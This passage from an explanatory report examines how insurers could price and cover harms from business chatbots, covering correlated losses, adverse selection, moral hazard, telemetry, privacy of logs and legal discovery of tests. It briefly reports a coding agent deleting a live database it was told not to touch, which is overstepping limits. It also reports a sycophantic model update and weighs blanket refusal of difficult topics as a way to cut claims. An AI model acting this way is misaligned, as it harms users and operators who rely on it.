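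Tracking also has a limit, because an insurer that wants no more than a third of its cover to depend on one developer will have to turn away many customers if that developer has 55% of the market.

### Reinsurance, pools and government backstops

An insurer can pay a reinsurer to take part of the loss. In the example, it might cover the first $100 million of losses in a shock year and pass on the remaining $900 million. This works well for hail in one town, because the reinsurer also covers places the hail didn't hit. After a model failure, many insurers could claim from the reinsurer at once, which is why Leung and colleagues call dependence on a few models the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover.

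Investors can take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds. They put up money in advance, earn high interest, and lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues, partly because investors have to set aside the full amount. Investors would also want to know how likely the disaster is, so a bond doesn't remove the need to estimate it.

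Developers could insure each other through a jointly owned company, as American nuclear plant operators do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The members would have a strong reason to inspect one another, because each would help pay for the others' failures. But a pool spreads losses best when it has many members of similar size. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google formed a pool, a large loss at one would fall mostly on the other two, and competitors might not want to show each other their safety problems.

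Governments can take the losses that remain. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of losses from an American nuclear accident, and the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion. The government is responsible for losses above that. After the September 11 attacks, the United States also created a backstop for terrorism insurance, which brought private insurers back into the market. Trout and colleagues describe that programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged companies to take less care.

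A government backstop is hard to justify for wrong refunds and bad advice at today's scale. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage, with some strain, disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. The example's $1 billion shock could ruin a small insurer but is well below that level. A public scheme would make more sense for catastrophic AI risks, which fall under a separate kind of cover.

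### Whether the risk is manageable today

Trout and colleagues consider accumulation risk "currently low or manageable through exclusions". Most deployments have narrow uses, each developer offers several models that fail in different ways, and developers repair known faults quickly. Insurers also keep their policy limits low. OpenAI's rollback within days supports this view, although the company was fixing a product it completely controlled.

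Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon is more pessimistic. Leung and colleagues cite his view that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company, but can't readily price a developer's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Dey's Reuters story on an October 2025 *Financial Times* report also quotes him as saying that the industry lacks "enough capacity" for model providers. According to that report, OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source said the real figure was much lower. The company had considered setting aside investors' money or creating its own insurance company. The immediate worry was multibillion-dollar copyright claims, so the story is weaker evidence about harm from chatbots' replies.

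The two views are partly about different customers. A shop that uses a chatbot can buy a $1 million policy without threatening its insurer, while a developer needs far more cover and is the source of the shared risk. Accumulation is therefore a much bigger obstacle to large policies for developers than to small ones for deployers.

Even for deployers, the optimistic view holds mainly for policies that name AI and limit what they pay. In older policies that cover AI without naming it, insurers have neither excluded shared failures nor counted them. Low limits will also protect insurers less as the market grows. Trout and colleagues want cover with limits in the billions by 2030. Even at AIUC's current top limit of $50 million, 20 policies for customers who all used the same model would expose insurers to a $1 billion loss, the same as the thousand policies in the example.

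## Guarding against hidden risk and reduced care

An insurer that limits how much of its cover depends on one model can still lose money on ordinary claims. The deployers who buy cover may be riskier than the insurer assumed when it set the price (adverse selection), and they may take less care once insured (moral hazard). Both problems arise because a deployer knows things about its chatbot that the insurer doesn't.

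### How a single price drives out safe deployers

Suppose two deployers could each face one $1 million lawsuit a year. The safe deployer has a 2% chance of being sued and the risky deployer an 8% chance, so their expected claims are $20,000 and $80,000. Such a loss would disrupt either business, so each treats a dollar of uninsured loss as costing $1.50. The safe deployer would therefore pay up to $30,000 for full cover, and the risky one up to $120,000.

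An insurer that can't tell the safe deployer from the risky one has to charge each $50,000 to cover its expected claims, ignoring any loading for expenses and profit. The safe deployer refuses because the cover isn't worth that much to it. This leaves the insurer with only the risky deployer, so it must raise its price to $80,000. The safe deployer goes uninsured, although it would have paid $25,000 for cover that costs the insurer $20,000 to provide.

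Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed that a choice of policies can separate the two. Suppose the insurer offers full cover for $80,000, or a policy with a $650,000 retention for $7,000. The lower price is what the insurer would expect to pay for the safe deployer, 2% of the remaining $350,000. This table adds each premium to the losses the deployer expects to bear itself, at $1.50 per dollar:

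| Choice | Cost to safe deployer | Cost to risky deployer |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Full cover for $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| $650,000 retention for $7,000 | $26,500 | $85,000 |

Given the choice, safe deployers take a policy with a large retention and risky ones pay for full cover, so the insurer can learn about their risk without asking. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining Stiglitz's Nobel prize, calls this screening through self-selection.

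The retention has to be very large to separate safe deployers from risky ones. With a $500,000 retention and a $10,000 premium, the risky deployer's total cost would be only $70,000, so it would choose the cheap policy too. The safe deployer therefore has to carry most of its own risk to show that it is safe. Wealth also makes the signal less reliable, since a rich company may choose a large retention because it can afford one.

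Competition can also make the arrangement unstable. If only 5% of deployers were risky, an insurer could offer everyone full cover for $23,000, which the safe deployers would prefer to the large retention. But a rival could then offer a policy with a $50,000 retention for $20,000. Only safe deployers would want that policy, and once they left, the first insurer would lose money at $23,000. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that such a market may have no stable set of policies.

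Their model also assumes that each customer buys from only one insurer. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko drop that assumption, and in their version high-risk customers buy extra cover without disclosing it. The risky deployer could buy the $7,000 policy and insure the first $650,000 elsewhere for $52,000, a fair price for its risk. It would then have full cover for $59,000 instead of $80,000, and the first insurer would collect $7,000 against expected claims of $28,000. An insurer can require a deployer to leave its retention uninsured, but an older policy with silent coverage might pay it anyway.

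### What deployers know and underwriters believe

A deployer knows things about its chatbot's risks that an underwriter who sees only an application form does not. It can check its chat logs to see how often customers ask about medication, and it knows how many complaints it has settled and which internal tests the chatbot failed. It may also be planning to switch to a cheaper model.

Two chatbots can look alike on an insurance application but carry very different risks. Trout and colleagues give the example of two voice agents that offer financial advice, where only one has strong filters and human oversight. They suggest asking who manages AI risk at the company, what powers that person has, and whether they can explain the main safeguards. A short interview would test this knowledge better than a form, because someone who has never worked with the safeguards will struggle to describe them.

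Underwriters are fairly confident in their clients' AI controls despite knowing so little about them. The Lloyd's Market Association's 2025 survey, described earlier, received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Only 18% of responses rated clients' controls inadequate, while 45% said the controls reduced the risk to an acceptable level in most cases and 37% said they were adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss. For the scenario closest to a chatbot, in which AI gives a client wrong advice, 89% considered the controls adequate, although a third didn't know whether clients were testing their systems properly. No scenario in the published analysis had more than 19 responses.

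Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries. Only 21% said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, and 30% said it was highly prepared on risk and governance.

Trout and colleagues see a "significant disconnect" between the two surveys. They compare Deloitte's 21% with the "nearly 50%" of underwriters who think clients' controls are adequate, which appears to count only the 45%. If both favorable answers are counted, 82% of the Lloyd's responses were positive, so the gap looks even wider. But the surveys asked different questions about different companies. The Lloyd's survey covered every kind of AI, including self-driving cars, and "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature" or "highly prepared". A shop could have adequate controls on a simple refund chatbot but no mature plan for agents. Underwriters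 may also have turned away the worst applicants, although Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. The underwriters were also mostly guessing, which is a stronger reason for concern than the gap itself.

### Whether careful companies buy more cover

Even when an insurer can't tell safe companies from risky ones, the safer ones may buy more insurance. A cautious company may test its chatbot thoroughly and also buy plenty of insurance, while a reckless one does neither. Economists call this advantageous selection. If it were common, an insurer that raised its premiums a lot to cover adverse selection would overcharge the cautious companies it wanted as customers.

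The best available evidence mildly suggests adverse selection. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) analyzes the Geneva Association's survey of insurance buyers. Companies that used generative AI more often, or had suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for cover.

But an insurer can see some of what makes these companies riskier. If it charges by the conversation, heavy users pay more, so their greater demand for cover doesn't hurt the insurer. It can also ask about past failures, and a company that has had one may have become more careful. In the same survey, more than 70% of medium-sized and large companies would pay at least 10% more for AI cover, compared with less than 40% of the smallest. This difference could favor the insurer, because larger companies can usually afford better controls.

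Claims data would eventually provide a better test. An insurer could check whether, among customers who pay the same rate, those with higher limits have more claims. That pattern would appear if risky deployers bought more cover, but also if cover made deployers careless. To tell the two apart, the insurer could track one deployer as its terms change. If the deployer's retention rises from $25,000 to $100,000 and its chatbot then fails fewer tests, the old terms were probably making the deployer less careful.

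### Who buys a $20,000 safeguard

The retailer from the pricing example has expected claims of $50,000 a year. Suppose a filter that checks each refund promise against the current policy costs $20,000 a year and would cut expected claims to $25,000. Again leaving loading aside, the retailer's yearly costs are:

| Insurance | Cost without the filter | Cost with the filter | Does it buy the filter? |
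|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $45,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a flat $50,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | No |
| Full cover at a price that reflects the filter | $50,000 | $45,000 | Yes |

Under the flat price, the retailer would spend $20,000 to save its insurer $25,000. So it skips the filter, more customers get false refund promises, and the retailer and its insurer together spend $5,000 a year more than they need to.

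Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analyzes two partial remedies, which are to leave the customer with some of the loss or to observe how much care the customer takes. The insurer can observe care when it sells the policy and adjust the premium, or wait for a claim and adjust the payment. If it can observe only the accident, it has to pay however careful the customer was. Arnott and Stiglitz explain that the customer will then normally take less care than society would want.

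Ge and Zhu's model of insurance for AI diagnosis includes the same problem. The AI company decides how much effort to put into improving its system, such as how much training data to collect, and the insurer can't see that effort. The insurer chooses a premium and the share of losses it will pay. Its offer must be good enough for the company to accept and must account for how little effort the company will make once insured.

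In *On Liability and Insurance* (1982), Shavell extended the analysis to companies that have to compensate other people. He concluded that liability insurance need not defeat the purpose of liability, because competing insurers have a reason to write terms that reward care. This is less reassuring when the maker of a small companion app couldn't pay a $5 million judgment. The company would lose no more than its assets, so it has too little reason to take care even without insurance.

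According to Francis-Pike and colleagues, some insurers are considering basing cover and prices on a company's AI controls instead of excluding AI altogether. To encourage care, the discount for good controls has to be large enough to justify their cost. With a 35% loading, the retailer's full premium was about $77,000. A 25% discount, the most that cyber insurers usually give for excellent security, would save the retailer about $19,200, slightly less than the cost of the filter.

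### Leaving part of the loss with the deployer

An insurer that can't observe the filter can still make the retailer pay for some of its own mistakes. It can set a retention, or use coinsurance, under which the customer pays a fixed share of every loss. It can also use experience rating, which bases next year's premium partly on this year's claims. This table shows how much the filter would save the retailer each year under different terms, if it halved both the small claims and the chance of a group claim:

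| Policy terms | Yearly saving from the filter | Worth $20,000? |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 retention on each claim | About $15,000 | No |
| Coinsurance of 50% | $12,500 | No |
| Experience rating, record given 9% weight | About $2,300, a year later | No |
| Experience rating, record given 83% weight | About $20,800, a year later | Barely |
| $25,000 retention and a 25% discount | About $22,700 | Yes |

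None of the first three is enough on its own. Coinsurance would work only if the retailer paid more than 80% of every loss, which would leave it with little insurance. Combining a retention with a modest discount works, and the insurer would only have to verify that the filter exists, not estimate its exact effect.

A retention also gives the retailer more reason to buy some safeguards than others. The retailer pays all of its $1,500 refund claims itself, so a filter that stopped only those would be well worth buying. A safeguard that stopped only the $2 million group claim would save the retailer just $25,000, because the insurer would have paid the rest. To get safeguards against its largest losses, the insurer therefore needs to offer a discount or require them directly.

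Making customers share losses has another drawback, which is that it weakens the insurer's reason to fight a lawsuit. *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice* (Danzon, 1985) gives this as part of the explanation for why American doctors typically had almost complete cover, although theory predicts that insurers would make them share the loss. Suppose $100,000 of legal work would reduce the expected award against a deployer by $200,000. An insurer that pays the whole award would spend the money. If the deployer pays 60% of the award, the insurer saves only $80,000, which is less than the legal work costs.

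Danzon also argues that doctors want insurance partly because courts make mistakes about what counts as negligence. Deployers have a similar reason to want full cover, since the law on chatbots is so unsettled that a careful company could still lose a lawsuit.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* suggests ordinary cover for clear events, such as a change to a database, and coinsurance with lower limits for losses that are only partly verifiable, including claims over what a model has said. Most chatbot claims would fall into the second group. These terms protect the insurer from doubtful claims, but they would leave deployers with weaker cover for most of the losses that chatbots cause.

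Experience rating rewards any improvement that reduces claims, even one the insurer doesn't know about. But it gives a companion app's maker little reason to prevent deaths. At the earlier middle estimate, the app would lead to one payment in 83 years, so a dangerous app and a safe one would usually have the same clean record. Experience rating also encourages deployers to settle small complaints themselves without reporting them, as drivers do to protect a no-claims discount, and the insurer then loses the early warnings it most needs.

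### When the application form is wrong

Insurers can require applicants to disclose what they know, but Trout and colleagues warn that policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, deliberately or because they misunderstood. Misunderstanding is easy with chatbots. For example, a retailer might say that its chatbot doesn't give medical advice because its instructions forbid it. Leung and colleagues would give such a limit a low score, since a chatbot can disregard an instruction. They cite reports that a coding agent at a company called PocketOS deleted a live database it had been told not to touch, using an access key that permitted the deletion. An insurer would learn more by asking what software blocks medical replies and how often that software failed in tests.

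A customer that gives an insurer a false answer can lose its whole policy. In July 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had said that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that this protected only the manufacturer's firewall and not its servers. Within two months the two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed.

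The threat of cancellation gives applicants a strong reason to check their answers. But Travelers found the problem only after the attack. If an insurer cancelled a policy after a chatbot injured someone, the victim might be left with a claim against a company that couldn't pay. Answers about chatbots would also be harder to judge. Investigators can check whether a server requires a second login step, but "we test our chatbot regularly" could describe 50 conversations or 50,000.

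Britain's Insurance Act 2015 has a milder remedy for business customers who make an honest mistake. If the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it can reduce the claim payment in proportion. A deployer that paid $50,000 when the correct premium was $80,000 would receive 62.5% of its claim. This suits chatbots better because a company can easily misjudge its own system. The insurer can still void the whole policy if the falsehood was deliberate or reckless.

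### Changes after the policy begins

A deployer's honest answer in January may be wrong by June, so a change-notice clause requires the deployer to tell the insurer about any change big enough to need a new test. The retailer would have to report that its chatbot had started answering questions about product safety, but not that someone had corrected a spelling mistake on the refund page.

A clause that required deployers to report every change would produce a great many notices and accidental breaches. The clause should also apply only to changes the deployer knows about. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, so a deployer whose provider did the same would have had nothing to report. If the insurer could suspend cover after each notice, deployers might put off updates that would make their chatbots safer. A fairer clause might continue the cover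 for 30 days while the insurer tests the new version and decides whether to change the price.

Repeated tests can catch changes that nobody reports. AIUC-1 certification already involves quarterly tests, and Trout and colleagues propose that companies that don't fix problems found in an audit should pay a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal. This would give deployers a reason to act during the policy year, but they need enough notice to find another insurer if they disagree with the result.

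Between tests, an insurer could use telemetry, which is data a system automatically reports about its own operation. Trout and colleagues compare it to the devices that record how a company's drivers behave. If the retailer gets a discount for its filter, telemetry can show whether the filter is still on. If a chatbot issues refunds, telemetry can show how many it issues and whether a human really approves the large ones.

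Other signals are harder to interpret. A rise in blocked replies could mean that the filter has improved or that the chatbot has got worse. The developer that supplies the data may also be at fault, and would then be supplying evidence against itself. If a deployer runs an open model on its own servers, no developer holds the data, so the insurer has to rely on the deployer again.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge meaningfully less when a company gives testers deeper access. This would also help with adverse selection, because a company with a safe chatbot has less to fear from an inspection. But a company that refuses access isn't necessarily hiding something, since it may have promised its users privacy.

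### The logs are private conversations

A companion app's logs can be more sensitive than the speed and braking data from a car's tracker, since they may contain a teenager's account of wanting to die. European data-protection law gives special protection to health information, so a deployer may be unable to share such logs without each user's explicit consent. Users might also stop asking for help if they knew an insurer might read their messages.

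The insurer can set a price without seeing names or whole conversations. It could have a language model check the logs on the deployer's servers and report only totals, such as the share of replies that misquoted a refund. For a small app, even totals can reveal too much. If the totals for a school's chatbot show one conversation about self-harm this week, staff may be able to guess which pupil had it.

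Privacy also conflicts with accuracy, because people have to check the conversations that an automated grader flags. In a companion app, these are likely to be the most private. The app in the pricing example has 200,000 crisis conversations a year. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of the good replies, people would have to read almost 2,000 of them to remove the false alarms.

As a compromise, an independent reviewer could read a small random sample of conversations under a duty of confidentiality and send the insurer only the error rates. This should be easy to arrange for a retailer, whose customers mostly ask about parcels. For a companion app, invented test conversations would protect users better but show less about how real users talk.

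A deployer that deletes its logs quickly protects its users' privacy but may be unable to prove an insurance claim. It could store the model version and settings for years and delete conversations after a few weeks unless they led to a complaint. But if a complaint arrived a year later, the conversation needed to prove the claim would already have been deleted.

### When test results become evidence

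In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Suppose a company tests its companion app, finds 24 undesired replies in 300 crisis conversations, and launches it anyway. If a user later dies, the family's lawyers can use the test report to argue that the company knew of the danger. If the company had advertised the app as safe, the report could also support a claim that it deceived the public.

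This can give a company a financial reason not to test. Suppose the retailer has no insurance, and its $20,000 safeguard includes a written test that shows what the filter must catch. Testing and fixing lowers its yearly cost from $50,000 to $45,000, of which $25,000 is the remaining claims. If the report raises the cost of those claims by more than 20%, the retailer would save money by never testing.

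Trout and colleagues say there is evidence of this problem in cyber insurance, where companies have suppressed the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. Insurers and their customers sometimes find lawyers more useful than safety engineers for limiting what they owe. A company may have its lawyers commission a test, hoping that legal confidentiality will protect the results. Sharing the results with an underwriter could end that protection, so the company has a reason to withhold them.

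Avoiding tests is risky, however. The tribunal ruled against Air Canada partly because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and a record of testing and repairs would have been useful evidence of that care. A court can also treat a failure to test as careless in itself. A test report does the most damage when it describes a serious problem that the company then ignored.

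Trout and colleagues want governments to make anonymous reporting easy and to change liability and court-disclosure rules so that companies don't gain by hiding what they learn. One option is to keep a test report out of court if the deployer fixed the problem within a set time. This would encourage testing, but it could also take away an injured person's best proof that the company was careless. A narrower rule could protect the report but leave the chat logs available, so the victim could still show what the chatbot said.

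Insurers' own policies can also penalize testing, because a test can reveal a problem that the insurer later cites as a reason not to pay. Insurers can remove this penalty without waiting for legislation. A policy that gives deployers time to correct a bad reply after a complaint could give them the same time after a failed test.

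## Judging whether insurance makes chatbots safer

A large enough discount on premiums can make a $20,000 filter worth buying. Legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether insurers offer such discounts and whether the discounts make customers safer. Nobody has enough chatbot claims to test this directly, so the evidence comes from insurance for cars, power stations, hospitals and computer networks.

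### Two views of insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers could sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. A regulator needs information to set standards and check who meets them, and insurers already collect much of it to set prices and pay claims. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that governments don't pay their regulators for performance, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

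This argument applies fairly well to the retailer's chatbot. The retailer sees only its own complaints, but an insurer covering 500 similar businesses could learn which filters are associated with fewer claims and share that with all of them.

Insurers have more tools than the premium. *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Tom Baker and Rick Swedloff, sorts them into seven categories. For example, an insurer can refuse a customer, write conditions into the contract, give safety advice, pay for research or lobby for stricter laws.

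Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often use these tools well. Insurance makes customers less careful, and most of what insurers do about this moral hazard restores only some of the lost care. It rarely makes customers safer than they would have been without insurance. Competition also gives insurers less reason to improve safety. If one insurer pays to make the retailer's chatbot safer, a rival that didn't pay for the work can offer the retailer a lower premium the next year. An insurer can also profit without reducing accidents, as long as it predicts them and charges enough.

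Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm. They disagree about how often, and about what has to be true for it to happen.

### When insurance increases care

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out those conditions. (Its author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, but AIUC did not fund the research.) The paper compares a company's care with the efficient level, at which another dollar of precaution would prevent exactly a dollar of harm. Insurance then has two opposite effects:

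Change in care = increase from the insurer's prevention work − decrease from moral hazard

Suppose the efficient level of precaution is 100 and the threat of lawsuits alone brings a company to 70. Insurance coverage lowers this to 55, so insurance makes the company safer overall only if the insurer's inspections and discounts add more than 15 points. Adding 25 would bring the company to 80, while adding only 10 would leave it at 65, more dangerous than it was without insurance. The insurer can improve very little at a company that was already at 98.

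The best-known reason for a company to start well below 100 is that it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. The companion app from the pricing example could expect to pay $5 million about once in 83 years, or $60,000 a year on average. If its maker has only $500,000, it expects to lose about $6,000 a year. A $20,000 safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $30,000 of expected payments but save the company only $3,000, so the company wouldn't buy it.

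If the law required the company to buy $5 million of cover, and the insurer could verify the safeguard, the safeguard would cut the premium by about $30,000 and pay for itself. The company wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because it would pay $60,000 to avoid an expected loss of $6,000. This is the standard argument for compulsory insurance.

The economist Judson Boomhower found evidence that insurance requirements can reduce harm when he studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds or carry insurance. About 6% of producers left the market at once, most of them small firms that tended to have worse environmental records. Pollution outcomes then improved sharply. A similar rule for companion apps might also work partly by forcing the riskiest ones to close.

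Companies also have other reasons to take too little care. Customers may not be able to judge a product's safety, and rivals can copy safety research without paying for it. Managers who expect to move on in a few years have little reason to worry about a rare disaster. A yearly premium helps with this last problem because it puts part of the disaster's cost into the current budget.

The paper then describes when insurers do enough to prevent accidents to outweigh moral hazard. They give the most attention to large policies, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, do best. Clear rules on liability also help, because an insurer that can avoid paying by hiring good lawyers has less reason to prevent the accident.

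### Which of these conditions chatbots meet

The paper is mainly about developers of the most advanced models and the disasters those models might cause. Applied to the three kinds of company in the chatbot market, its conditions give a mixed result:

| Condition | Retailer | Small companion app | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and customers leave care too low | Partly | Yes | Mainly for rare disasters |
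| Policy large enough to get an insurer's attention | No | No | Yes, if anyone will sell it |
| Clear rules on who pays | Fairly clear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Enough claims to learn from | Yes, across many retailers | No | No |

According to the paper, insurers are likely to add little to safety when accidents are small, frequent and hurt a company's own customers, as with bad chatbot advice. Customers notice an unreliable chatbot and go elsewhere, so competition already pushes companies to fix it. This is plausible for refund errors, since customers will complain to a retailer whose chatbot keeps misquoting refunds.

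The argument that market pressure makes chatbots safer is less convincing for companion apps. When OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025, the users who tried it before release liked it. Competition can therefore favor chatbots that agree with users' delusions, and the paper mentions cases of "AI psychosis" as an exception to its view that users can judge these products. Market pressure also does little to protect people who never chose the chatbot. The publishers whom Google's AI Overviews linked to scams couldn't protect themselves by switching to another search engine.

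Companion apps have the most to gain from a good insurer, but they would be the hardest for an insurer to make safer, because claims against them are rare, the law is unsettled and their policies are small. Retailers are easier to insure and need an insurer's help less.

### What other kinds of insurance have achieved

Insurers have had their clearest successes with things they could test or inspect. In 1894, when electricity was a new hazard, they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products for fire risk. Trout and colleagues take it as a model for AI standards. The number of electrical fires would be poor evidence of the laboratory's effect, though, because wiring and building codes improved over the same period and nobody can observe how many fires the United States would have had without it.

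Car insurers went further and tested a product their customers couldn't redesign. According to CSIS, they funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which was founded in 1959 and has influenced car design through its crash-test ratings. The institute's Matthew Brumbelow later found that cars with headlights it rated "good" had about 19% fewer night-time single-vehicle crashes per mile than cars with headlights rated "poor". The study shows that the ratings reflect real crash risk, but it is weaker evidence that insurers made headlights better, since car makers also faced government rules and buyers who wanted better lights.

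*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites an American study which found that safer drivers were more likely to let a car insurer monitor them, and became 30% safer still when they did. It also cites strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. An average across all insured drivers would hide both effects.

Insurers and professionals can learn from pooled claims what to prevent. In the 1980s American anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, a study of insurers' files on finished malpractice cases. Many of the worst injuries involved breathing problems that better monitors could have detected. Trout and colleagues say the project led to practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. But use of these monitors was growing anyway, and the project's own researchers later found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had been falling since the 1970s,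 before the monitors were common. The claims files helped identify the problem, but it is uncertain how many lives they saved.

Nuclear insurance comes closest to the ideal of premiums that reflect safety. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums by up to about 40% based on what it finds. It was already insuring plants at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. After the accident, plant owners set up their own inspection body and a mutual insurer that covers only members of that body, and safety improved substantially. But the owners had other reasons to change, since another accident anywhere could have ruined the whole industry and the federal regulator could revoke their licences. The premiums may have helped, but nobody has separated their effect from those of the other factors.

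A study of underground fuel tanks has a better comparison. Michigan stopped using a state fund to pay for leaks, and tank owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that costly leaks fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. This is good evidence that risk-based premiums work better than a flat charge, but it doesn't show that tank owners were more careful than they would have been with no cover at all.

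Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for chatbot insurance and the most discouraging. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed to make companies more secure. According to CSIS's summary of their study, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they may also have financed more attacks. Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham reported that new data tools had changed insurers' behavior very little and were "largely symbolic".

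Cyber insurance was still profitable. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. Insurers can set prices that cover their total losses without knowing which customers are careful, but such prices give customers no reason to become more careful. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) gives a more favorable account of cyber insurers, saying that more data eventually helped them give better safety advice. It also notes that regulators became more active after an attack on a major American oil pipeline, so later improvements in security weren't all due to insurers.

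Directors' and officers' insurance shows that insurers may not supervise even large customers. Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout that market and found that insurers neither monitored companies' management nor helped companies prevent lawsuits. One explanation is that the managers who choose the insurer are the people it would monitor. A chatbot company's executives might likewise prefer an insurer that asked few questions about the product's design.

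Chatbots share some features with the successes. A tester can run thousands of conversations before a customer sees the product, and this is more like a crash test than a judgment about a company's managers. But unlike a car's design, a chatbot may change the week after it is tested. The market for chatbot insurance also looks a lot like early cyber insurance, with new companies competing for customers and keeping their claims data to themselves.

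### Deployers buy the cover, but developers control the model

Most companies that buy chatbot cover are deployers, and an insurer can only ask them to do what is in their power. A retailer, for example, can correct its refund page, narrow the topics its chatbot discusses, add a filter or send difficult customers to a person. If the underlying model tends to agree with users' delusions, the retailer can't retrain it and can only write instructions that discourage this or rent a different model.

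The developer's contract shields the developer from much of the cost. Like other AI vendors, OpenAI limits what it owes a business customer to a year's fees. Suppose the retailer pays $40,000 a year and a faulty update leads to its $2 million group claim. The retailer could recover at most $40,000 from OpenAI, or 2% of the loss. After paying the claim, the retailer's insurer could usually sue OpenAI in the retailer's place, but the same cap would apply.

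CSIS reports that developers promise to cover business customers for copyright and similar claims, but not for wrongful death, injury or defamation. Because there are few leading developers to choose from, many large deployers accept terms that they would refuse from other suppliers. Small companies have even less choice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found the same pattern in the United Kingdom in December 2025.

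A cap in a business contract doesn't stop an injured person from suing the developer directly. Families are suing OpenAI this way over ChatGPT, so the company already has a strong reason to make its own chatbot safer. The incentive is missing mainly for models that other companies rent.

Insurance adds little to OpenAI's own incentive to make its chatbots safer. Dey's story reported in October 2025 that the company had up to $300 million of cover, a figure that is disputed. EconoFact and CSIS were still relying on that report in 2026, so the current amount is unclear. Thirty wrongful-death settlements of $10 million each would use up $300 million. If the policy also covers copyright claims, even less would be left for injuries.

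OpenAI's insurance premium is too small to influence the company. Suppose it paid 10% of its reported $300 million limit, a very high rate, or $30 million a year. A 25% discount for better safety would save it $7.5 million, about 0.15% of the more than $5 billion it is estimated to have spent on research and development in 2024. An insurer might have more influence by refusing to cover a product, but OpenAI might be able to go without the cover. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) put the money OpenAI had raised from investors at $60 billion, 200 times the reported limit.

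Developers can cover much of their own risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered creating captives, which are insurance companies that they would own, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for years. Self-insurance avoids moral hazard, because the company still pays for its own mistakes. But it also means that no outside insurer inspects the company. A captive's managers work for the company they insure, so they are unlikely to refuse it cover if a new model seems unsafe.

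Even ordinary insurance may not cover harm caused by a developer's design choices. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that blamed the design of its products for social media addiction. If courts treat lawsuits over companion apps the same way, insurers won't pay for the consequences of a deliberately addictive design and will have no reason to discourage it.

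Insurers of deployers could still put pressure on developers, as car insurers do on car makers. Drivers buy the insurance and can't redesign the car, but published ratings affect which cars they choose. If a safer model cut the retailer's premium from $77,000 to $67,000, 5,000 similar retailers would save $50 million a year by using it, and its developer could advertise the saving. An insurer would need enough claims or tests to distinguish failures caused by the model from those caused by each retailer's documents and instructions. It would also have to publish the results, which competitors could use for free, so insurers would probably have to pay for the tests jointly, as they do for crash tests.

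### Fewer claims without less harm

Even an insurer that monitors its customers closely is trying to reduce what it pays, which isn't always the same as reducing harm. In a study of insurance for employers, Talesh found that insurers mainly taught companies how to avoid discrimination suits and did less to prevent discrimination. Chatbot deployers could similarly learn more from their insurers about avoiding lawsuits than about preventing harm.

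One way to reduce undesired replies would be to refuse difficult subjects. The companion app in the earlier example has 200,000 conversations a year with people in crisis, and gives an undesired reply in 8% of them, or 16,000. Refusing to discuss suicide could eliminate most of these, but it would also withdraw 184,000 acceptable replies. Whether users would be safer depends on what they did next. Some might call a crisis line that the app suggested, and others might move to a worse chatbot or tell nobody.

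Disclaimers are a cheap way for chatbot companies to reduce their liability. Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI partly because ChatGPT warns users that it makes mistakes. The warning may have helped the journalist doubt what ChatGPT said about Walters, but it didn't make the statement more accurate. Unless tests showed that disclaimers led users to check more answers, an insurer that gave a discount for them would be rewarding a better legal defence.

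A companion app could also reject teenagers or people who mention mental illness, leaving its insurer with fewer deaths it might have to pay for. If those people moved to an uninsured app, total harm could stay the same or rise even as the insured companies' records improved.

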